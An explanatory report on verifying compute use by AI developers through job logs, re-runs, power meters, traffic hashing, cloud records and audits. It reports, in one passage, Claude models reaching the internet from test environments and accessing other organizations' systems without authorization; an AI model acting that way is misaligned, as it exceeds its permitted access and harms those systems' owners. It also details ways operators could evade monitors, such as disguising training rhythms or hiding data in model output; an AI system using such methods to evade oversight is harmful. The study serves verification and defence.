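A Verifier can also reduce the number of chips it has to account for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes dividing some of a cluster into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and very slow links to everything else. The pods could still answer text requests, but they would be too poorly connected to train a large model together. One pod, working alone at 45 percent utilization for all 90 days, could do only about 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP. If 12,000 of the example's 20,000 GPUs were in pods, the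 residual on the other 8,000 would be about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. However, the bandwidth limits might rule out legitimate work with images or video, and better methods of training over slow links could make the limits ineffective.

### Exaggerated declarations

In a threshold case, a developer wants to understate the computing that went into a model, but in compute accounting it can gain by overstating the computing that went into harmless work. If the developer in the example inflated its declared operations to match 45 percent utilization, the accounts would no longer show any slack, and the developer could use that capacity for a secret run of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

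The main defence is to re-run a small part of the declared work. For a training run, Baker and colleagues' method works roughly as follows:

1. The developer declares the code, the data and the checkpoints it saved along the way.
2. The Verifier chooses pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random.
3. A computer that both sides trust starts from the earlier checkpoint in each pair, repeats the training and compares its result with the later one.

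For inference, the Verifier can re-run a random sample of requests. In either case, the developer should commit to its records before it learns which parts the Verifier will choose. A nightly root of the job log would serve as this commitment if the log contains hashes of the code, inputs and outputs.

Random sampling works well when a large share of the declared training segments is false. If 22 percent of the segments never ran, and re-running a false segment reliably exposes it, the Verifier has more than a 99 percent chance of catching at least one by re-running 20 random segments. If only 1 percent are false, the Verifier needs to re-run about 300 for a 95 percent chance.

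A successful re-run shows that the declared program produces the declared result, but not that the developer got the result that way. The Verifier therefore needs further checks that make a false record hard to construct. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring a random starting point for the model and a random order for its training data. The Verifier can also test whether each checkpoint shows the most memorization of its most recent training data, as a real one should. Some checks have to cover the whole record, because a random sample will probably miss, for example, the point where a developer has joined the records of two different runs.

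Researchers have done only limited testing of these checks, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that new attacks are possible. Reinforcement learning is a particular problem because the model generates training data during training, so the developer can't shuffle the data beforehand.

A developer can also exaggerate its computing in ways that survive a re-run:

| Exaggeration | Why a re-run may miss it | Extra check |
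|---|---|---|
| Declaring the same work several times | each copy gives the right result | look for near-duplicates |
| Declaring code with unnecessary calculations that never ran | the result is the same without them | examine the code; check whether the model is as good as its declared computing would suggest |
| Declaring a large model's answers but obtaining them more cheaply | the large model gives the same answers | require its intermediate results too |

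Baker and colleagues consider unnecessary calculations the hardest of these to detect. An auditor would have to distinguish padding from ordinary bad programming, which is common in large research projects.

Re-running and compute accounting also support each other. A developer that has to explain nearly all its computing has little left over to fabricate a convincing training record. This protection is weak when the unexplained residual is large, so a Verifier who starts with a poorly documented cluster can't rely on it.

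Where to re-run the work is also a practical problem. The computer needs access to the developer's code and models, which may be among the developer's most valuable secrets, and the Verifier has to be sure that nobody has tampered with the computer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls such a facility "a tall order" for rival states. The results may also differ slightly between types of chip, or even between two runs on the same chip. Baker and colleagues report that these differences were small compared with the signs of cheating in some training experiments, and they think developers could remove the differences from inference with little overhead.

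### What a power meter can rule out

For option B, the Verifier multiplies the energy the chips used by the number of operations they perform per joule. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, examined how precise this estimate can be when the operator is trying to cheat. They found that power draw constrains covert compute only weakly if the Verifier has little information besides the meter readings.

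Operations don't use a fixed amount of energy. On an Nvidia A100, the most energy-intensive 32-bit operations in the study used 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each, while 8-bit operations on zeros used 0.79. The number format made most of the difference, but the values being multiplied could also nearly double the energy used. A Verifier who doesn't know how much energy the declared work used has to allow for the highest plausible amount. If the work used less, the operator can use the difference for hidden operations without raising the total above what the declared work alone might have used.

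Hidden work also needs time on the machine. Kimpson and colleagues combined the two limits:

hidden operations ≤ the smaller of:

- (uncertainty in the energy of declared work + uncertainty in idle energy) ÷ energy per hidden operation
- time left free by the declared work × peak rate of the hidden work

As declared work increases, the uncertainty in measuring it can conceal more hidden work, but less time is left to run that work. In the worst case for the A100, the declared 16-bit work used 42 percent of the machine's capacity. The other 58 percent of the time was free for 8-bit operations, which the chip can perform twice as fast. The hidden work could then reach 116 percent of the machine's 16-bit capacity for the whole period.

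This bound is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes everything favours the cheat at once. In a test, Kimpson and colleagues matched the energy of honest and cheating runs and hid work equal to 41 percent of the machine's capacity. The true limit on the work that can be hidden from a meter that also checks the declared number format is therefore between 41 and 116 percent.

More information reduces the bound considerably. Each row below keeps the conditions of the rows above it:

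| What the Verifier knows or assumes | Most hidden computation, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 116% |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it at a known clock speed | 34% |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy as two AI calculations in the study | 7.1% |
| The GPU stayed in use, so its idle power was not that of a cold chip | 5.9% |

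The bound falls to 34 percent only if the Verifier knows the chip's clock speed, which no deployable method can check yet. Without knowing the clock speed, re-running the work leaves the bound at about 100 percent. The fall to 7.1 percent depends on an assumption about what the cheat wants to do. Kimpson and colleagues based it on 8-bit calculations from a real language model, which used about five times as much energy per operation as the hidden operations that used the least.

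In the earlier example, option A left a residual of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 11 percent of the cluster's peak capacity. Only the last two rows of the table improve on that. If the lowest bound applied to the whole cluster, about 9 × 10^24 operations could still be hidden. This is only a rough comparison, since Kimpson and colleagues studied single A100s and have no equivalent bound for a cluster. They also read energy from a counter on the chip, whereas an external meter would include losses from power conversion and cooling, which would loosen the bound.

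The same formula affects the idle time in the accounts. An A100 with no work drew between 63 and 96 watts, depending on what it had just been doing. Together with meter error, that variation is enough to hide realistic AI calculations using about 5 percent of the chip's capacity, so a chip that looks idle on a power meter may be doing a little work.

Even the lowest bound assumes that the declared work really ran. An operator can declare a fictional job and use all the energy attributed to it for a secret one, so the Verifier still has to re-run samples of the declared work.

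### Recognizing undeclared work

In Option C, the Verifier records the electrical pattern of approved work and later looks for anything that differs from it, so it doesn't need to count operations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests making the recording while an inspector has temporary access to the code and can see what is running. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this approach on one Nvidia H200.

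A sensor clamped around the GPU's supply cable recorded 23.4 hours of current. The declared work was idling and two stages of inference: reading prompts and generating text. Kimpson trained a detector only on recordings of this declared work. The detector scored each five-second window by how unusual it looked and flagged those above a threshold. It raised an alarm when it had flagged three out of five consecutive windows.

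The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows that contained training, even when the training ran alongside inference or had altered timing or power use. In a day-long test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among periods of inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

These results depend on a sound reference recording, and Kimpson found that only some faults in the recording are easy to notice. When the recordings left out idling completely, the detector was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the GPU's idle time, so a Verifier would quickly see that something was wrong.

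In another test, the detector learned what to expect from recordings without idling, but its threshold was set using recordings that included idling. This pushed the threshold so high that the detector missed all 188 hidden episodes. It also raised no alarms during declared work, so it appeared to be working perfectly.

A dishonest operator could cause the same kind of silent failure by training a model while the Verifier makes the reference recording. When training made up about 5 percent of the recordings that set the threshold, the detector no longer caught the hidden run that most resembled declared work. This is a serious weakness because the operator controls the GPU during the recording. The absence of an alarm is evidence of compliance only if the Verifier knows what was running during the reference recording.

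The Verifier can test the detector by running some training to see whether it raises an alarm. This would have exposed the detector with the missing idle recordings, which flagged only 0.17 percent of ordinary training. But the detector corrupted by training would have passed, because it flagged more than 99 percent of ordinary training while missing the hidden run. The test therefore has to resemble the hidden work the Verifier is worried about. Inspectors also need to attend several recording sessions. A detector using Kimpson's short reference from a single day flagged 29 percent of the same text-generation work on other days.

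The experiment was small, with one GPU, a model with 168 million parameters, and less than half an hour of declared inference on the test day. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, a rate that would produce more than 2,000 false alarms an hour across 20,000 separately monitored GPUs. An alarm also shows only that the work was unlike the declaration, so legitimate work that the operator forgot to declare would trigger one too. None of the hidden runs was adapted to evade the detector, and Kimpson cites an earlier detector, based on the chip's own readings, that caught only 43 percent of training under one unfamiliar disguise.

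A single meter for the whole building would be simpler than a sensor on every GPU. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated such a meter in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. In large training runs, thousands of chips calculate together and pause roughly once a second to exchange results, so the building's power rises and falls with them. The rhythm drifts as individual machines slow down or recover. A test for a fixed rhythm detected 98 percent of runs without drift but only 23 percent with moderate drift. Kimpson and colleagues used a method that follows the rhythm as it changes, already used to track signals in sonar.

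This method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training in five-minute samples, with false alarms in 1 percent of samples without a large training run. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second. Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of disguising the training. Only one, extreme variation in the amount of work between pauses, defeated the method in five-minute samples, hiding the training in up to 73 percent of them. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87 percent of runs disguised this way.

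In small training experiments, the disguise also increased the computing needed to reach the same model quality by 93 to 267 percent. If that held for large models, a cheat who used the example's entire residual of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP would get a model no better than one from an undisguised run of 4.5 to 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The disguised run would still exceed the legal threshold, but there would be less reason to attempt it.

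All the power readings in this study came from a computer model, so the detection rates are predictions. Other machinery with a similar rhythm could cause false alarms, and a large enough battery between the chips and the meter could smooth out the rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues did not model such a battery.

Neither experiment included a large declared training run. Both tested for training on machines that were supposed to be doing inference, so the methods are best suited to a company's inference pool. On a training cluster, the declared run would itself produce the pattern these methods detect. A Verifier would have to distinguish one training run from two, or notice that a declared run had finished early and another had taken its place. The earlier example had this kind of slack, and these experiments don't show that electrical measurements can find it.

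### Checking what leaves the cluster

A secret training run is much less useful if its owner can't get the model out of the cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a device that would hash all traffic between a cluster and the outside world. As in Cankaya's proposal, the Verifier would receive only the hashes, and could later have a secure facility check randomly chosen parts of the traffic against the declared work. If 0.1 percent of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record.

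The device also has to stop the operator from hiding messages in the technical details of the traffic. It overwrites the parts of each packet that the sender could choose freely, and releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries almost no information. Neither side has to trust the other's electronics, because passive optical splitters copy the light in the cables and let each side check what the other's equipment is sending.

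The paper is a design and feasibility study, and nobody has built the device yet. The largest leak it identifies is in the output of AI models. The same model can give slightly different answers each time it runs, so a re-run has to tolerate small deviations, and an operator could use these to hide about 0.1 bits of data per token. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs that each generated 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. With 20,000 GPUs it would take about 23 days. Inference that gives exactly the same result every time could close most of this leak.

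Even a perfect device wouldn't stop a secret run. It would only make it harder to get the results out of the building, and some useful results are tiny. A developer who wants to know which of two training methods works better needs only a single bit. The design also requires guards and sensors to make sure there is no other way out.

### Using the log as the declaration

In Cankaya's proposal, the operator also provides a "manifest" that lists what each stretch of traffic contains. The Verifier uses the manifest to choose what to examine but doesn't trust it. The secure facility then compares the manifest with the hashed traffic.

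A job log can be used in the same way. Its entries make specific claims that outside evidence can contradict:

| Claim in the job log | How the Verifier can test it |
|---|---|
| These nodes were busy at these times | compare the times with electricity readings for each server |
| No job was using these nodes | check whether they were off or drawing only idle power |
| The job ran approved inference | compare its electrical pattern with a witnessed recording |
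| The job turned this checkpoint into that one | re-run a random part of the training |
| The job sent these results out of the cluster | compare them with the hashed traffic |

A Verifier with a power meter could tell that a server had been busy, but without the log would have nothing to compare the reading with. The comparison works only if the log entries give more than a job name and a number of GPU-hours.

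Poor records count against an honest operator under this system. If a job's record is missing, the Verifier can't confirm the work, and the job's GPU-hours go into the residual. If a repair has changed a job's end time to its start time, the electricity readings won't match the log. Cankaya would fail an operator outright for being unable to produce the contents behind a hash, but would investigate a re-run that gives the wrong result, since a technical fault could be responsible.

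Cankaya doubts that totals alone would be enough for an agreement between rival states. A total can help show that nobody trained a very large model in secret, but an agreement might also restrict which models a company runs or what it uses them for, and those rules can be broken with far less computing. A model with a trillion parameters needs roughly 2 × 10^12 operations to process one token. The 2 percent of GPU-hours missing from the example's log could process about 700 billion tokens at 45 percent utilization, or 70 billion at 4.5 percent.

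## How much proof different readers of the logs need

How complete a job log must be depends on who is reading it. If the log omits 2 percent of a cluster's GPU-hours, a company that wants to stop employees from misusing its GPUs might accept the gap, but a government worried about how a rival uses its models might not.

Readers also suspect different people. Records are sufficient evidence for a reader if nobody the reader suspects could have hidden a workload that matters and still produced the same records. Suppose a company copies every job record to a server that its cluster administrators can't access. The copy is good evidence for the company if it suspects the administrators, but much weaker evidence for a regulator who suspects the company, because the company controls both the original records and the copy.

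| Evidence | Company checking its staff | Regulator checking a company | State checking a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job log on the cluster | weak if the suspect can edit it | the company's own claim | the rival's own claim |
| Copy on a separate company server | independent of the cluster's staff | still the company's own claim | still the rival's own claim |
| Cloud provider's bill | independent | independent, unless the provider helps the company cheat | doubtful, because the rival may control the provider |
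| Readings from the reader's own meter | rarely necessary | independent | independent only if the rival can't tamper with the meter |

### A company checking its own staff

An honest owner wants to know what its cluster is running, and has to worry about employees with private projects and intruders with stolen passwords. Job logs are most useful in this case because these people control only part of the system.

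Suppose an administrator runs a private job on one eight-GPU node for 48 hours over a weekend and deletes the job's record on Monday. If the finance department receives a copy of every new record within the hour, comparing those copies with the database will reveal the deletion. If the administrator starts the program without Slurm, there is no record to copy, and the company needs GPU readings from the node to detect the job.

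Unlike most outsiders, the owner can also question the administrator, search the node the same day and check whether a supposed repair produced a repair ticket.

It can usually tolerate a missed job as well. The weekend job used 384 GPU-hours, which would be worth $768 at $2 per GPU-hour. At 45 percent utilization, an H100 node could do about 6 × 10^20 FLOP in that time. The EU's threshold of 10^25 is about 16,000 times as large, so a regulator interested only in the threshold could ignore the incident.

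Some companies also have to watch their AI systems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) mentions four cases reported by Anthropic in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organizations' systems without authorization. A company that lets AI agents submit jobs can treat them much like employees. Each agent should have its own account, so that its jobs appear under its own name, and no agent should be able to change the accounting records.

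These precautions work less well against a senior manager who runs both the cluster and the server that holds the copy. The board could reduce that risk by having the copy sent to an outside firm.

### What cloud providers already know

A regulator has to consider that the developer may be lying, so it needs records that the developer doesn't write. If the developer rents its machines, the cloud provider already has some of these records.

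In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that cloud providers could act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators, somewhat as banks do in the fight against money laundering. They rate record keeping by providers as "highly feasible" because providers already collect most of the data it requires, which they use to bill customers, maintain their machines and detect fraud. Their findings draw partly on interviews with six commercial providers.

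| Data | Do providers collect it? | Could a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Machines rented and hours of use | yes | very difficult or impossible |
| Power use and traffic between nodes | yes | partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Activity of the accelerators and their memory | some do | partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, training data and settings | no | providers normally can't inspect these |

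The first row can settle some questions without a job log. For example, if the GPUs in the earlier cloud bill for 737,280 GPU-hours were H100s, they could have done at most about 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP, even with 8-bit numbers. That is roughly half the EU threshold, so the regulator doesn't need to know what ran, provided that the developer used no other machines and didn't start from a model that had already taken a lot of computing to train.

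For a bill ten times as large, the maximum would be about 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the provider couldn't tell from the bill alone whether the customer had trained one large model or several small ones. It would have to find out what kind of work the customer was doing. Heim and colleagues suggest the provider could collect a declaration from the customer and compare it with power use, network traffic and chip activity.

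Software can already do some of this sorting. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95 percent accuracy. But they warn that the test data came mostly from researchers running the workloads themselves on a few kinds of hardware. Real customers' workloads would be more varied, and even a 5 percent error rate might be too high when a mistake could lead to a false report to a regulator. At that rate, a provider that classified the Solar Open cluster's 224 multi-node sessions would get about 11 wrong.

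A more basic objection is that the customers in these tests weren't trying to hide anything. Ansari rates workload classification as ready to deploy only in cooperative settings, because nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate evasion. Heim and colleagues expect classification to be harder when customers disguise their work. They compare such disguise to "structuring", in which criminals split a large bank transaction into small ones to avoid an automatic report.

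A developer could also split one training run among several providers and stay below the limit on total computation at each. It would still need an unusually powerful cluster at each provider, so Heim and colleagues want providers to measure how fast a customer is computing as well as the total. Ansari describes a related proposal for providers to set warnings at fractions of a legal threshold. Neither measure helps when a company trains on machines it owns, as Google does, because the provider and the developer are then the same company.

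The objection about cooperation weakens workload classification more than it weakens billing records. A customer can change its network traffic patterns without anyone's help, but it can't easily rent 1,000 GPUs and be billed for 100. Provider records are therefore good evidence that a small customer could not have crossed a threshold, but much poorer evidence of what a large customer did with its machines.

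### How a financial auditor would test a job log

Financial auditors have several ways to check that a report from a client's computer system, such as a list of unpaid invoices, is complete. These methods carry over quite well to job logs.

One way to check that a job log is complete is to trace items from an independent source into it. That source could be electricity readings for each server, the cloud provider's bill, or the checkpoints in a storage system that another company runs. For example, an auditor could pick 100 server-hours at random from those when the meter showed heavy use. If 3 percent of all such hours belong to no recorded job, the sample has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them.

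Auditors also look for gaps in numbered documents, such as cheques and invoices. Slurm's job numbers allow the same check, but the auditor has to know where the sequence should begin and end. An operator who deletes the last 50 jobs of the year leaves no gap, since no later number follows them.

The auditor can prevent this by submitting a trivial job at the start of the period and another at the end. If Slurm numbers them 70,001 and 75,001, the operator has to account for 4,999 jobs in between.

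An auditor can also check who could have changed the system. The auditor would list everyone who can edit the accounting database, alter Slurm's settings or log in as root, then examine the changes made during the year and ask who requested and approved a sample of them. A week with "nojobs" turned on and no approval would be a serious finding, even if nobody could identify a missing job. It would also be a concern if the same person could run large jobs and edit the records of those jobs. When these controls work well, auditors can do less tracing.

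The auditor should also run the query that produces the log, or at least watch someone run it, because a company that hands over a printout has chosen what to include.

Some of these tests work better than others against a dishonest owner. Financial auditors assume that senior managers can override the controls in any company. Tracing still works in that case if it starts from records the owner doesn't control, such as electricity readings or provider bills. A regulator with a limited budget should therefore spend most of it on obtaining those records, and less on reviewing the company's access rules.

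### Four levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a scale for how much confidence an audit of an AI company can provide. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) differ in how much access the auditors have and how far they rely on the company's word. The levels cover safety and security in general, but each also involves some evidence about computing:

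| Level | Length of audit | Evidence about computing | Can it find undisclosed training runs? | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | weeks to a few months | company's statements about training | no | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | months | compute allocation records; samples of training logs | no | about $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | several years | detailed logs and compute accounting, with cryptographic proof of origin | major ones, if the compute accounting is adequate | several million dollars a year |
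| AAL-4, very high | continuous | tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure; hardware attestation; surprise inspections | even relatively small ones | several million dollars a year |

A job log would first become useful at AAL-2, where auditors see compute allocation records. But Brundage and colleagues state that an AAL-2 audit cannot detect undisclosed training runs. The auditors examine samples and assume that these are typical and that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

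Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for leading AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. If every company followed that advice, auditors would have allocation records but would still largely have to trust that there were no hidden runs. The boundary between the levels isn't absolute, because an AAL-2 auditor who also checked electricity readings against the log might catch a company that hid a run carelessly.

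At AAL-3, the example of an auditor's conclusion is that compute accounting "confirms no undisclosed runs exceeding the agreed threshold". This is a weaker claim than that nothing else ran, but it is far more practical because it allows a small amount of compute to remain unaccounted for.

AAL-3 would satisfy most regulators, but Brundage and colleagues think a very sceptical party would still not rely on it when the stakes were very high. In January 2026, they described AAL-3 as very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible. They estimated that AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

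Gaps in compute records can themselves be evidence for an auditor. Brundage and colleagues note that a company unable to account for its own computing may not fully understand what it is doing, or may be trying to mislead the auditor. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do, and they want a fair process for settling disputes. An operator that has let old job records expire would have a better excuse if it had agreed in advance how long to keep them.

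### A rival state

A state can give orders to the developer, the cloud provider and the electricity company at once, so a bill that is independent of the developer may not be independent of the government. A state can also spend years preparing a deception, and its engineers can take chips apart in a building that no foreigner may enter.

A mistake is also more serious for a government checking on a rival than for a regulator. A regulator that misses a hidden run may still find out later and fine the company. A government that limits its own AI development because it wrongly believes a rival has done the same might not be able to catch up.

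For these reasons, Baker and colleagues, Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, and Cankaya's proposal treat the operator's software as untrusted. The job log is then only a declaration, which the other side has to test with physical checks and re-runs.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that a country might need AAL-4 to verify an AI safety agreement between the United States and China. At that level, several independently chosen teams would inspect the facilities at short notice and destroy samples of the hardware to look for tampering. People who revealed computing that had not been accounted for could claim a reward.

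Ansari finds that the hardware a treaty would need most, such as tamper-resistant meters on chips, is the least developed. Inspectors could start visiting data centres now, but visits take a lot of labour and can't show what happens between them. If governments insist on the highest standard of proof, they may wait years for an agreement they could have started checking earlier with weaker tools. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how much damage a hidden run could do in the meantime.

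A state that distrusts its rival should still ask for the rival's job log, because the log can make other evidence more useful even when it reveals nothing by itself. Suppose a defector reveals that 2,000 of the rival's GPUs were used for a secret project in May. Without a log, the rival could say that the project was ordinary research. But if it had provided daily roots of a log that listed those GPUs as under repair in May, it would have to explain a specific false statement.

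### What a log gives away

A competitor could learn a lot from a job log, even though it contains no model. A job that holds 8,000 GPUs for ten weeks reveals the scale of a company's next model and roughly when it might appear. If the company then moves half of those GPUs to reinforcement learning, the log shows the change of plan long before any announcement. User names show who is working on what, and repeated restarts suggest that a run is in trouble.

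The fields that would help an auditor most are also among the most sensitive. Links between checkpoints, for example, reveal how many stages a model went through and which experiments the company abandoned. Hashes hide the contents of the code and data, but not the size, timing or order of the jobs.

Heim and colleagues suggest dividing the information by sensitivity. Regulators could request high-level usage data, while detailed records would stay confidential unless an investigation or court case required them. Heim and colleagues also warn that measurements from inside a node might reveal details of a customer's data, even if nobody reads the data directly.

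A company can let an outside auditor see more if it controls how the information leaves the building. Brundage and colleagues point to company mergers, where a "clean team" examines a rival's secrets but has no part in decisions that those secrets could influence. Similarly, an AI company could let auditors examine the full job log on its premises, using monitored computers. The auditors might take away only their findings, for example that all 100 sampled server-hours matched a recorded job. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that companies may still worry about leaks if several competitors use the same auditor.

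Such arrangements depend on contracts and courts, so they are much less useful between rival states. A national log might also reveal how much computing a military project uses. A state could hand over only roots and hashes, but to have the underlying records checked, it would still have to trust a facility like Cankaya's with its secrets.

### What the rules require in December 2026

Current rules mostly ask companies for totals and safety documents, and leave them to decide which records to keep behind the totals.

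The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language or images and its training took more than 10^23 FLOP. The AI Act adds duties above 10^25 FLOP. The Act requires providers to document the computing used to train a model and the training time. The Transparency Chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) provides a form for recording this information.

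According to the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, companies give the EU's AI Office its share of the information in the completed form only on request, and the request must state its purpose and legal basis. The AI Act also lets the Commission ask for additional information it needs to assess compliance. That could include job logs, but a company can't hand over logs it has already deleted. The AI Office's powers to request information and impose fines were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

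California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, uses the same figure. Both laws mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. California also requires developers that redact a published document to keep the full version for five years. Neither law, as enacted, requires a developer to keep job logs or show them to anyone.

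A 2023 US executive order required companies to report the existence and location of any cluster with fast enough networking and a capacity of more than 10^20 operations a second, roughly the 16-bit peak of 100,000 H100s. The order didn't make job logs public, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

In September 2026, six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). According to Mascellino, the accord calls for controls on leading models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to oversee them all. The companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to Stan (2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model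 safety’*). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

| Rule | Compute threshold | Main duties | Job logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models; 10^25 for extra duties | document training compute and training time; manage serious risks above 10^25 | no specific duty to keep them; regulators could request them |
| California | 10^26 operations | publish safety plans; report serious incidents | no duty to keep or show them |
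| New York | 10^26 operations | publish safety plans; report serious incidents | no duty to keep or show them |
| White House accord | none reported | internal controls; internal and external checks; board oversight | none mentioned in Mascellino's account |

Ansari found in April 2026 that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on computing totals that companies reported themselves. None had an independent technical way to check that a company had disclosed every relevant training run.

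The new auditors may need job logs even though no rule mentions them. A company might claim that it monitors every model during training, and an auditor could confirm that the monitoring works on each model the company lists. To check whether the list is complete, the auditor would have to start from the computing done on the cluster and trace it to the listed models. If the company deletes its step records after a month, as SchedMD's sample configuration does, an auditor who starts in January 2027 could not see most of the step records from 2026.
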